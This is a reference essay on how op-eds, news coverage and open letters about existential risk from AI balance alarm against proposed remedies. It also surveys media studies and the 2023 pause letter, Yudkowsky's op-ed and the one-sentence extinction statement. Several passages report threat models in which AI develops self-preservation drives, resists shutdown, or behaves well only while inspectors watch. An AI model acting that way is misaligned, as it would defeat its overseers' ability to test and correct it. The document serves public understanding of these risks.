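# Alarm and solutions in public writing about existential risk from AI

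## What a public warning about AI consists of

Since 2023, scientists, company heads and campaigners have warned the public in newspaper articles, books, essays and open letters that artificial intelligence (AI) could kill everyone or leave people permanently without control over their own future. Reporters have spread these warnings further. The writers describe similar dangers but differ in what they want done about them. One ends with the terms of a treaty, while another describes the danger and proposes no response. People who study these warnings professionally disagree about whether that difference matters and which kind of writer is right.

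### Existential risk

The usual name for the danger is existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in 2002, according to *Existential risk*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers. He defined it as a risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second half of the definition covers outcomes other than extinction, such as a worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that killed hundreds of millions and from which the survivors rebuilt.

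AI researchers disagree about how likely AI is to bring this about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by independent experts, lists three conditions for people to lose control of AI systems. The systems must be able to undermine control, tend to use that ability, and be in a setting that lets them. The most worried researchers find it plausible that future systems will meet all three conditions. Sceptics answer that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found a similar split among 111 researchers and engineers. Some saw AI as a tool that people control, and others saw it as an agent that they may be unable to control. About half (51%) agreed that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives towards self-preservation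 and control, and 35% agreed that people can always turn a misbehaving AI off. Only one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough. Still, 43% called catastrophic risks overstated while 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least some people held both views.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median answer was 5%, and the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high estimates. More recently, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported a survey in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. That question was about policy,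 so the answers don't show that anyone's estimate of the danger has risen. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of tests on AI models, found only weak support for scenarios in which people lose control. It attributed this to the immaturity of the tests and explicitly did not conclude that the risk is low. A writer warning the public therefore has to decide how certain to sound, as well as what to include.

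### Framing

Scholars of communication call such choices framing. In *Framing*, Entman (1993) defines it as selecting some aspects of reality and making them more salient in a text, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, to promote a particular view of the matter. In Entman's account, a frame can have up to four functions: defining a problem, identifying a cause, passing a moral judgement and recommending a treatment. Entman's example is American foreign news during the cold war, in which reporters picked out certain civil wars as problems, named communist rebels as the source, condemned the rebels' conduct as atheistic aggression, and recommended US support for the other side.

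A writer who warns about AI can do the same four things. The problem might be a machine that nobody can switch off, the cause a race between companies, the judgement that the race is reckless, and the treatment a treaty to end it. In Entman's account, a frame need not perform all four functions, and some writers leave out the treatment on purpose. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no specific policy recommendations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* (2025). Its purpose is to inform policymakers.

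But an omission can have consequences. Entman's first illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. The first would save 200 people for certain. The second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. On average both save 200 lives, and 72% of people chose the certain one. When the researchers instead said that 400 people would die under that programme, only 22% chose it. The outcome was the same, but the first description left people to work out the number of deaths for themselves.

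Unlike the people in the first example, Americans in the months before the 1991 Gulf War did not see every option in the news. Their political leaders argued over two responses to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, immediate war or sanctions probably followed by war, and news coverage kept to the same two. News reports rarely mentioned negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait because no leading politician was arguing for it. With so little coverage, negotiation won few supporters, so politicians had no reason to take it up. On this account, a remedy that gets no coverage has trouble winning the support it needs to be adopted.

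Entman grants that readers can think of a solution for themselves, as professors routinely ask their students to do. But he cites research by several political scientists and psychologists suggesting that on most public questions people are not so well informed or energetic, and rely on what the text supplies. There is no obvious reason why AI would be an exception.

### Op-eds and news reports

How far a writer is expected to fill the fourth place depends on the kind of article. An op-ed is a signed opinion article in a newspaper or magazine, often by an outside writer, and people who teach the form nearly always ask for a recommendation. Duke University's *How to Write an Op-Ed Article* (2013), by David Jarmul, contrasts the op-ed with "a news story that simply describes a situation". It tells academics that analysis alone is not enough, and nor is a call for more research or a suggestion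 that the opposing sides work out their differences. The course notes in Clean Energy Futures' *Resources on Writing an Op Ed* rule out "hand-wringing" and ask the writer to say explicitly what the reader should do. *Innovations in Public Involvement*, from the New Jersey transport planning agency NJTPA, adds a commercial reason, that newspapers are looking for a specific, actionable point of view rather than general support or outrage.

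*How to Write an Op-Ed* (Seglin, 2017), a one-page template from the Harvard Kennedy School, allots two or three paragraphs to introducing the subject, four or five to the problem, four or five to the solution, one or two to conceding something to the other side, and a last one to a call for action. The solution gets as much space as the problem, about a third of the op-ed.

All this is advice, and editors do not necessarily enforce it. The Washington Examiner's rules for contributors (2026) require an opinion and exclude articles that only report the news, but they do not require a remedy. In *Op-ed Writing*, the OpEd Project, which trains people to write for opinion pages, suggests a structure of argument, evidence and answers to critics, but says that even this is "not a rule". Its model of a simple op-ed is a piece arguing that a policy is bad and explaining why. An op-ed that only raises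 the alarm about AI is still an op-ed, although it goes against the most common advice on how to write one.

News reporters follow a different convention. They describe events and attribute opinions to the people who hold them. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, for example, attributes both the estimate of at least a 10% chance of human extinction and the description of that chance as "ridiculously high" to Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Reporters treat remedies the same way, so if nobody they quote has proposed one, they would have to break the convention to supply it.

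Reporters who attribute a warning to its source still have a lot of room in how they present it. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of the companies that build the most advanced AI signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement about the prospect that AI will soon automate AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, and wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". The broadcaster CNA's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare, leaders warn* (2026) told readers that the signatories were calling on the government to help slow down the release of the most advanced models. This summary turned a request for the means to slow down, in case they were needed, into a request for the slowdown itself. Entman had something like this in mind when he argued that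 journalists can follow every rule of objective reporting and still leave most readers with one dominant version of events.

### Solutions journalism

Some journalists have tried to change what counts as news in the first place. The author Tina Rosenberg co-founded the Solutions Journalism Network, a nonprofit, in 2013, as Mathematica's *Tina Rosenberg on the Role of Evidence in Solutions Journalism* recounts. Solutions Journalism Network's *What Is Solutions Journalism?* defines the practice as "rigorous and compelling reporting about responses to social problems". The network's test for a story, in Solutions Journalism Network's *How do I know it's Solutions Journalism?*, has four criteria, and every story should meet all of them to some degree:

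- **Response.** The story is about something people have done about a problem, and how it worked or why it failed.
- **Insight.** It draws out lessons that others can use.
- **Evidence.** It gives data or observations that show whether the response was effective.
- **Limitations.** It says where the response falls short, and where else it might fail.

Op-ed writers and solutions reporters both go beyond describing a problem, but an op-ed writer argues for a remedy, while a solutions reporter examines one, whether it succeeded or failed. Most of the large remedies for existential risk from AI, such as a treaty against superhuman AI, are still proposals, so there are no results to examine. The Solutions Journalism Network does allow stories about novel responses with little evidence behind them, provided that the reporter is open about the lack and explains why the response is still newsworthy.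 Otherwise the nearest thing to evidence is precedent. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy*, written by a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, cites the international bans on blinding laser weapons and on CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. A solutions reporter would want to know how closely either case resembles AI, since AI has much more commercial value than blinding lasers, for example.

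PauseAI's guide tells campaigners to pair the danger with hope, because people who hear about the danger feel dread, "and that makes us not act". Whether dread has that effect is a question for research on fear appeals (messages that describe a threat to move people to act against it) and on efficacy (the belief that a remedy would work and that someone is able to carry it out). The guide also tells campaigners not to protect their credibility by hiding how worried they are. Campaigners can follow both instructions if they think the remedy has a fair chance, but they have to choose between them if they privately think it will probably fail.

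### Four questions

Public warnings about AI range from a single sentence to a whole book, and comparing them takes some fixed points. Four questions apply to every case below:

1. What is the danger, and how sure is the writer?
2. What is the remedy, and how specific is it?
3. Whom does the writer ask to act?
4. How much of the text goes to the danger and how much to the remedy?

The first covers Entman's problem and cause, and the second covers his treatment. The third is included because a treatment may never happen if nobody in particular is responsible for carrying it out. The fourth is a rough measure of salience.

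*Pacing the Frontier* illustrates these questions. It warns that AI may advance faster than anyone's ability to understand or control it. The signatories call this "a real risk" and say that the speed is hard to predict, but do not mention extinction. They ask the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing down. The request is fairly specific about the purpose of the tools but does not say what they are. One signatory, John Schulman of the company Thinking Machines, added that the laboratories should start designing such mechanisms voluntarily before the government acts. The request takes up 27 of roughly 160 words. The paragraph before it explains why no company or country can easily slow down alone, which could count as part of either the danger or the remedy, so answering the fourth question takes some judgement as well as counting.

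An invented example makes the second and third questions easier to see. Suppose that an op-ed consists of these three sentences:

> AI companies are trying to build systems that can design their own successors. Nobody, including these companies, knows how to make such a system stick to the goals people give it. If one of these systems pursues other goals, we may be unable to switch it off, and everyone could die.

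This is threat only. The author could add a fourth sentence:

> Governments, companies and citizens must come together, before it is too late, to make sure that AI serves humanity.

Formally the piece now has a remedy, and more than a quarter of its words go to it. Yet nobody could say a year later whether the governments, companies and citizens had done as the author asked. This is the sort of ending that Jarmul warns academics against. Now suppose that the author strikes it out and writes instead:

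> The Senate Commerce Committee should vote this autumn on a bill that bars any company from letting an AI system design its successor until federal inspectors have watched the company shut that system down. If your senator sits on the committee, call their office this week and ask for a yes vote.

The danger is described in exactly the same words, but half of the text now covers the remedy. It gives a named committee a task with a deadline, and some readers something to do this week. It also gives the author new opponents, who could believe everything the text says about the danger. One can point out that the Senate has no authority over a laboratory in China. Another can say that the inspection would prove little, because AI models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and a system that shuts down for inspectors might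 not do so afterwards. A specific remedy can also be inadequate. "Sign my petition by Friday" is more specific than most treaties, but it is nowhere near enough if the first three sentences are true.

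## How often news coverage of AI is about catastrophe

Few news articles about AI mention a danger to humanity's survival. In the largest count that separates this danger from others, about 3 in 100 articles from January 2022 to October 2024 mentioned it. Yet in Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, a critic who had earlier written a book on coverage of social media and Big Tech calls the panic around AI "so much more extreme". A small share could still be a lot of alarming articles, because the number of articles about AI rose sharply in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Alarming articles are also probably easier to remember than others.

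### The 27-country count

The figure comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, a 2025 paper by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos. They searched a database of online news for 41 AI-related keywords and got links to about 1.2 million English-language articles. They kept articles from national news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning, then tried to download the text. Paywalls and dead links blocked most of the downloads, leaving 42,853 articles from 168 outlets in 27 countries.

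GPT-4o, an AI model made by OpenAI, did most of the reading. It picked out the articles that described an effect of AI on people or society and wrote a short summary of each harmful effect, 47,731 in all, from 16,312 articles. Two of the researchers sorted 1,060 of these summaries themselves. They began with a list of risks that others had compiled from government and company policies, and added a category whenever a harm did not fit. Existential risk was one of the 16 categories they had to add. GPT-4o then sorted the remaining summaries, with these results for the six categories that it handled best:

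| Category | Examples | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | over-reliance on AI, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | sexual deepfakes, child abuse material | 8.3% |
| Existential | extinction, loss of control over AI | 7.2% |
| Environmental | energy and water use | 1.9% |

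An article can appear in several rows. The percentages exclude articles that report no harm, and including them lowers the share for existential risk from 7.2% to about 2.8%, or about 1,180 articles. Even the lower figure overstates how much coverage is about existential risk, for two reasons. The category includes loss of control that leads to war or cyber conflict, which may not threaten humanity's survival. It also counts a business story with one sentence about extinction the same as an op-ed entirely about it.

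The classifier, GPT-4o, also made mistakes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed and wrongly included items and equals 1 when there are no errors, averaged 0.60 across all the categories. Allaham and colleagues therefore kept only the six of the twelve categories in which the model found at least 70% of what the human coders found. If it missed 30% of the mentions of existential risk and wrongly included none, the true share would still be only about 4% of all AI articles.

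The missing articles are harder to allow for. The researchers obtained the text of only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and newspapers that charge for access are largely absent. Some of these newspapers publish many op-eds, so the sample may underrepresent the kind of article that warns of catastrophe. It also includes only English-language articles and none from Latin America.

### What counts as existential

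*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) is a companion count that applies much the same method to 31,252 articles from the US, the UK, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. It covers the same months and uses the same database, so its results are not independent evidence. But it uses different categories, seven taken from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of risks. None of the seven is specifically for existential risk. Extinction is included in "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", along with unreliable chatbots.

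This category covered 20.0% of the US articles that reported harm and 21.4% of the Israeli ones, the highest shares among the six countries. In the 27-country count, existential risk made up 6.7% in North America, so quoting the 20% as the share of American news about AI catastrophe would exaggerate it about threefold. GPT-4o was much more accurate with the MIT categories, averaging 0.90 on a sample of 300, but that accuracy is of limited use because the category is so broad.

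Other differences between countries were larger. Economic, social and environmental harms appeared in 44.6% of the South African articles that reported harm and in 25.1% of the Israeli ones. The researchers suggest that the South African figure may reflect the importance of social justice in African countries, but they leave fuller explanations to people who know the countries. In the 27-country count, the figure for existential risk was lowest in Africa and highest in Europe, at 9.0%, where it still ranked fifth among the six categories.

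### Left and right

Across the 27 countries, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1% of their harm-reporting articles, slightly more often than left-leaning outlets, which mentioned it in 6.8%. The share was much higher in right-leaning outlets in Oceania, at 23.1%, but this is weak evidence because there were very few articles from those outlets.

Allaham and colleagues also read examples of safety coverage from the US articles in the six-country sample. They found that right-leaning outlets wrote about AI that might annihilate humankind or escape human control, while left-leaning outlets wrote about AI's unreliability, such as ChatGPT's "crude guardrails that can be easily broken". Readers of left-leaning outlets could therefore see much about unsafe AI but little about extinction. However, this comparison is based on examples rather than a count, and right-leaning outlets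 supplied only 5.8% of the US articles.

The researchers found no politicised language in this category, but they did find it in articles on misuse and discrimination. Right-leaning outlets warned that the government would use AI to "push a leftist agenda", while left-leaning outlets warned that AI would spread far-right conspiracy theories. So by October 2024, extinction had not become a partisan subject the way bias had, although some outlets covered it more than others.

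### What human coders found before ChatGPT

Human coders can judge what an article emphasises, which is hard to do with keywords, but they cover far fewer articles. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, had three graduate students code 208 articles from The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal for 40 features. The study included only articles that mentioned AI in the title or first paragraph. The students' agreement on a shared subset was generally above 0.80, where 1 is perfect.

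The study is recent, but its articles date from July 2021 to June 2022, before ChatGPT. Only a separate count of articles runs to 2024. The 2021–22 coverage in the three newspapers was cautious rather than excited or fearful. Benefits dominated in 46% of the articles and drawbacks in 37%. The most common complaint, in 53%, was that AI did not work well enough. Nine in ten articles were mainly about the present. The word "superintelligence" hardly appeared, and journalists who used it tended to do so to criticise it.

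Only "a few articles" mentioned a threat to the existence of humanity, and five mentioned mass unemployment. The sample is too small to show much more than that. If 3% of articles mention extinction, a sample of 208 will include about six that do, which is too few to compare newspapers.

The students also recorded whom the journalists quoted. Of the articles that quoted only people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, 71% were mainly positive, compared with 12% of those that quoted nobody with such a stake. Activists appeared in eight articles, seven of which were mainly negative. These results fit the convention that reporters attribute opinions to others, and suggest that the tone of coverage could change quickly if different people, or the same people with a different message, started talking to reporters. The articles are from 2021 and 2022, so they can't show whether that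 happened when prominent researchers and company heads began to warn of extinction in 2023.

Older counts are even less help. One covered 3,098 articles published by The New York Times, The Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo between 2010 and May 2021. More than half referred to biased data, surveillance, cyber-attacks or disinformation, and these references became more frequent over time. But the researchers used lists of phrases to search for these four risks and had no list for extinction, so the count doesn't show how often the articles mentioned it.

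### Comparisons and clusters of words

Catastrophe can also enter an article as a comparison. João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied The New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. They found that all three commonly likened AI to nuclear weapons or climate change, according to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*. Such comparisons may cause readers considerable dread even if the article never describes how AI could kill everyone, and a classifier that looks for stated harms might miss them.

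Another approach is to identify topics by computer, without a list of risks chosen in advance. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) used a program to group words by the contexts in which they occur, then labelled each group. They analysed 371,312 newspaper articles from January 2018 to June 2024 and about 1.4 million posts from verified Twitter accounts. In the selection of topics they published, the one labelled "existential risk" came from Twitter, and its nearest words included "take over", "destroy" and "wipe out". The closest newspaper topic was labelled "X-risk campaigns". Its nearest words included "doomsday" and "autonomous weapons", but also "originally appeared", presumably from the notice websites print under republished articles. The method shows only which words occur in similar contexts, and an article that mocks the idea of doomsday uses much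 the same words as one that predicts it.

### Coverage in 2026

The most recent count, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), was done for the media-monitoring company CARMA. It covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 markets, published from January to June 2026, and tracks 16 narratives. "AI as an existential threat" was not among the four most common, which were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner, and the arms race between countries.

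Even so, coverage had become more critical. The negative share rose from 13% in 2025 to 28%, and the positive share fell from 57% to 47%. Sanchis attributes the change to cybercrime, misinformation, lawsuits, job losses and military uses of AI. Systems that escape human oversight had been the leading risk in the coverage in 2025, but in the first half of 2026 they fell behind cybercrime, misinformation, autonomous weapons and surveillance. The comparison is slightly inexact because the 2025 sample, described in CARMA's *Hype, hope or harm?*, came from 37 markets rather than 45.

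Much of what the public reads about AI is business news, which keeps the average tone positive. Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports that 47% of 498 Danish articles about AI in companies were positive, based on a hand count. An earlier review of 30 studies, cited in the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of the research. Extinction is hardly relevant to an article about a firm's new accounting system, so its share of AI news would probably stay low even if journalists took the danger very seriously.

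All these samples end before September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning of extinction and public attention surged. No comparable count of later coverage seems to have appeared by early December. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a live monitor of AI incidents and hazards in the news, and has noted that these are getting more coverage but make up a falling share of all AI news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) covers themes such as synthetic media, child safety and cyberattacks. A researcher's prediction about the next decade is not an incident, so the monitor is a poor guide to how much coverage such predictions get.

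### The missing count of remedies

None of these studies reports how many of the articles about existential risk mentioned a remedy, or how specific the remedies were. This is a serious gap because the complaint that news coverage spreads alarm without solutions is a claim about that number.

Some of the categories come close to measuring coverage of solutions to existential risk. Vicsek and colleagues found "power, regulation and oversight concerns" in 27% of their articles, but they coded these as a drawback of AI, and an article can criticize weak oversight without proposing a remedy. In Sanchis's breakdown of AI governance coverage, 22% was about regulation, 17% about audits and testing, and 3% about safety research. Sanchis also recorded who was presented as responsible for AI's future, with governments and regulators first at 35% and AI companies and developers next at 32%. These figures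 help show who was expected to act, but they concern AI in general rather than existential risk. The "guardrails" in this coverage were mostly protections against deepfakes, cybercrime and misuse of personal data, and a law requiring labels on synthetic video would not stop a system that resists being switched off.

Counting remedies would take some care but not a huge amount of work, because the 27-country sample contains only about 1,180 articles on existential risk. Coders would have to read each one and note whether it mentions a response, who is supposed to carry it out, and whether the journalist endorses the proposal or only quotes it. The nearest existing work is Horvathova's 2024 master's dissertation at the London School of Economics on how British news outlets portray AI as an existential risk. Horvathova closely read selected articles, focusing on science fiction and on who holds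 power in the debate, so the dissertation can't be used to estimate a percentage.

According to the University of Manchester, Magalhães criticises journalists for presenting AI as inevitable and says they should arguably have given more space to people who call for "radical resistance" to how companies develop and deploy it. Entman made a similar point about negotiation before the Gulf War. If news reports treat more powerful AI as inevitable, readers are left to choose how to adapt to it, and a proposal not to build it will look eccentric, however many experts support it.

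## Three warnings from spring 2023: a pause letter, an op-ed and one sentence

Three texts did much to bring human extinction into the news about AI. They appeared within ten weeks of each other in spring 2023, shortly after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, and differed sharply on remedies. An open letter asked AI laboratories to pause for six months. An op-ed called on governments to halt the most advanced AI everywhere, by force if necessary. A one-sentence statement warned of the danger and deliberately proposed no remedy. The texts also had different authors, lengths and tones, so differences in their reception can't be attributed to the remedies alone.

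### A pause of six months

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to steer powerful technologies away from large-scale harm, dated its letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) 22 March but made it public about a week later. The letter presents much of the danger through questions about whether people should let machines flood the media with propaganda, automate all the jobs, or develop nonhuman minds that might eventually "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It never mentions extinction and says only that AI "can pose profound risks to society and humanity". Someone who worried about jobs and thought the rest was science fiction could still agree with a good part of it.

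The letter is more definite about the remedy. It calls on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories don't act quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write common safety rules, which outside experts would audit. The letter also lists seven things for developers and policymakers to work on, including a dedicated regulator, tracking of large stocks of computing power, legal liability for harm and public funding for safety research. By our count, four of the letter's seven paragraphs are about the remedy, two are mainly about the danger, and the last is about a flourishing future with AI.

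The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation used in training in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), but gave no number. It also conceded that the longer-term measures would take more than six months. The pause was meant to start that work and help build political will for it.

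*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reports that almost none of the early signatories who explained themselves had signed with much hope of a pause, and that a large majority did not foresee an apocalypse. For the paper, two MIT students sent 143 emails to early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke to 21 people. The computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Another signatory, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. They signed because they wanted developers, regulators and the public to pay attention to the speed of AI development. Peter Reiner, a professor of neuroethics, believed that the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious. Only about a quarter of the emails got a response, and people with reservations may have been keener to explain themselves. But Max Tegmark, the institute's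 president, also told The Guardian (2023) that he had not expected the letter to stop the companies, and it did not.

The letter was much more successful at getting attention. Fortune (2023) opened its report with Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the six-month moratorium. A six-month pause fits into a headline more easily than seven governance measures do. Six months later, more than 30,000 people had signed, and the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credited the letter with having "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". That is probably too much credit, since GPT-4 itself had given people plenty to talk about. Still, a specific remedy can help a campaign even if hardly any of its supporters expect it to be adopted. But readers who take the request literally will conclude that the campaign failed.

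### An indefinite halt

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign the letter because he thought it understated the danger and asked for too little. TIME published his op-ed on 29 March, the day the letter became public. Yudkowsky predicts that the most likely result of building a superhumanly smart AI in anything like present conditions is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He calls this "the obvious thing that would happen", not a remote chance.

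Yudkowsky argues that nobody understands how today's AI systems work inside well enough to make them care about people, and that a superhuman AI that did not care would use the atoms people are made of for something else. People could not stop it, any more than an 11th-century army could defeat a 21st-century one. It would not need a body at first, because it could email DNA sequences to laboratories that produce proteins on demand. Researchers could not learn from the failure, because they would be dead. He thinks making such an AI safe could easily take 30 years, so a six-month pause seems to him beside the point.

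He calls for a worldwide, indefinite moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs (the chips that train AI), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use for training, lowering the cap as training methods improve. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, the others should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". Nuclear-armed allies should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. He proposes specific measures but doesn't say how large a training run must be to fall under the ban. The measures are all for governments to carry out, and he suggests nothing for ordinary readers to do.

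By this reference's count, the op-ed has 35 paragraphs, and the last eight cover the remedy. Only three of those contain its terms. The other five introduce it, imagine the relief if it were adopted, and repeat the demand and the warning. Most of the first 27 are about the danger, although seven discuss the letter or the six-month pause it proposed. Paragraphs are a crude unit, since one consists only of the words "Shut it down." But the op-ed clearly gives the solution a much smaller share than the Harvard template, which gives the problem and the solution equal space.

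Yudkowsky thought a halt might work but did not expect governments to carry it out. In a note he added on 31 March, he wrote that he expected everyone to die, a view he later defended in a book. The op-ed itself is slightly more hopeful. In it, he writes that he felt "a tiny flash of hope" because people outside the industry had been reacting to the danger by suggesting that perhaps nobody should build such an AI.

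In one small test, readers did not dismiss the op-ed. In April 2023, the Existential Risk Observatory's *AI X-risk in the News* surveyed 350 Americans before and after they read or watched one of seven news items, with 50 people per item. Among those given Yudkowsky's op-ed, the mean estimate of the chance of human extinction rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase for any item. It rose by about 4 points for another TIME op-ed, by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy, although concern rose equally after both, by 1.3 points on a scale of 0 to 10. With groups this small, a few very high answers could account for much of the gap in the estimates. There was also no control group, and people who answer the same question twice within minutes can guess what the researchers hope to see. The results suggest that the talk of airstrikes did not stop readers from taking the danger seriously, but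 they can't show whether it made them less willing to support the remedy.

### How force became the story

Only two sentences in the op-ed are about the use of force, but they dominated some of the coverage. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted to "threaten to nuke countries" that kept developing AI. It argued that an airstrike on a Chinese or American data centre would start a war, and that no nuclear power could persuade another to stop working on AI. It also mentioned harms that AI already causes, but said little about the op-ed's explanation of how AI might kill everyone. When The New Yorker discussed ways of stopping AI that May, it also quoted the op-ed's words about an airstrike and a nuclear exchange.

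Yudkowsky replied that he had not proposed nuclear strikes. He meant that countries should be prepared to bomb a data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. The text supports this. Vice's headline is harder to fault, because the op-ed ranks preventing extinction by AI above "preventing a full nuclear exchange". That ranking follows if advanced AI will kill everyone, since a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, but to a reader who doubts the premise it sounds like a willingness to risk billions of lives on the basis of a guess.

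Yudkowsky could have left the two sentences out. Every enforceable treaty implies some force, but most op-eds that call for one do not describe it. In a note of 30 March, he argued that leaving the sentences out would have been dishonest. Laws and treaties rest on force, he wrote, and a writer who proposes one should state the force involved so that opponents can argue that it is too much. Vice made that argument, among others. Critics also fairly objected that most international agreements bind only the countries that sign them, so an alliance that threatened to bomb outsiders would be extraordinary. Yudkowsky partly granted this. His precedent was Israel's 1981 airstrike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor, but Iraq could not have responded with nuclear weapons.

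The op-ed's prediction that everyone would die, like its discussion of force, made it hard to take seriously. On 30 March, Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about the pause letter and the op-ed. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she answered the question about the letter by citing a "comprehensive process" and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the administration had published the previous October. Doocy then quoted the op-ed's prediction and asked whether she agreed that this "does not sound good". Jean-Pierre laughed along with the room and called it "pretty dramatic". Asher (2023) reported the exchange in The Independent under a headline about her laughter, *Karine Jean-Pierre laughs as Peter Doocy asks*.

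Nobody at the briefing had mentioned airstrikes. Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* didn't mention them either, but it reported the prediction and the call for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium. Without its two sentences on force, the op-ed would have avoided Vice's headline, but it would probably still have been laughed at. The letter was received more politely but achieved little more. The blueprint's principles cover matters such as data privacy and discrimination, and none would require developers to pause a training run.

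### One sentence and no remedy

The third text was the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which the San Francisco nonprofit released on 30 May. In 22 words, the signatories say that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. They give no probability, cause or date. Beyond calling for the risk to be made a priority, they propose no remedy, and they do not say who should act.

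Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, explained the omission to The New York Times by saying he did not want "a very large menu of 30 potential interventions", because that "dilutes the message". Roose (2023) reported in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* that the statement was kept short to unite experts who shared a general concern but disagreed about the specific risks or how to prevent them.

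A long list of policies can lose signatures quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of the experts accept each of 30 proposals, that their objections to different proposals are unrelated, and that nobody signs a text containing a proposal they reject. Only about 21% (0.95^30) would sign the full list. Real signatories are more forgiving, as Vardi's signature on the pause letter shows, and someone who rejects one proposal is likely to reject similar ones. The loss would therefore be smaller, but it could easily include the people whose names matter most.

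The heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, all signed the one-sentence statement. Roose noted that the pause letter had few signatures from those laboratories. An executive who signed the letter would have been calling on their own company to stop its most important work, while signing the statement committed them to nothing. The statement had far fewer signatories than the letter, a little over 350 at its release, but it was harder to dismiss as the opinion of outsiders. Some people, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, signed both.

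The names were part of the message. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced their concerns only in private, and said that even AI researchers wrongly believed there were just "a handful of doomers". Researchers who believe this have a reason to keep quiet, and their silence reinforces the belief in others. A public list of names can break this cycle without addressing policy. The list also stays useful after publication. In a comment under *Statement on AI Extinction*, the center's announcement, one signatory described showing the text and selected names on a slide in almost every talk to charities, business leaders or officials.

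Major outlets focused on the danger of extinction, as the center had hoped. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted this in *AI #14*, and added that when a reporter raised the subject at the White House this time, "no one laughed". This may have had more to do with who signed the statement than with its lack of a remedy, since the pause letter proposed a remedy and nobody laughed at that either.

The sentence proposed no remedy, but remedies still appeared in the news coverage. Roose reported that Altman and two colleagues had recently proposed cooperation among the leading AI makers, more technical research and an international body similar to the one that oversees nuclear energy. Altman also supported government licences for the makers of the most advanced models. Readers therefore saw the warning alongside proposals from the head of a company that the rules would govern. Hendrycks was much vaguer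 in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), which calls for "guardrails" and for institutions to prepare for the danger. If a warning does not include a remedy, reporters will probably get one from whichever signatory is easiest to quote.

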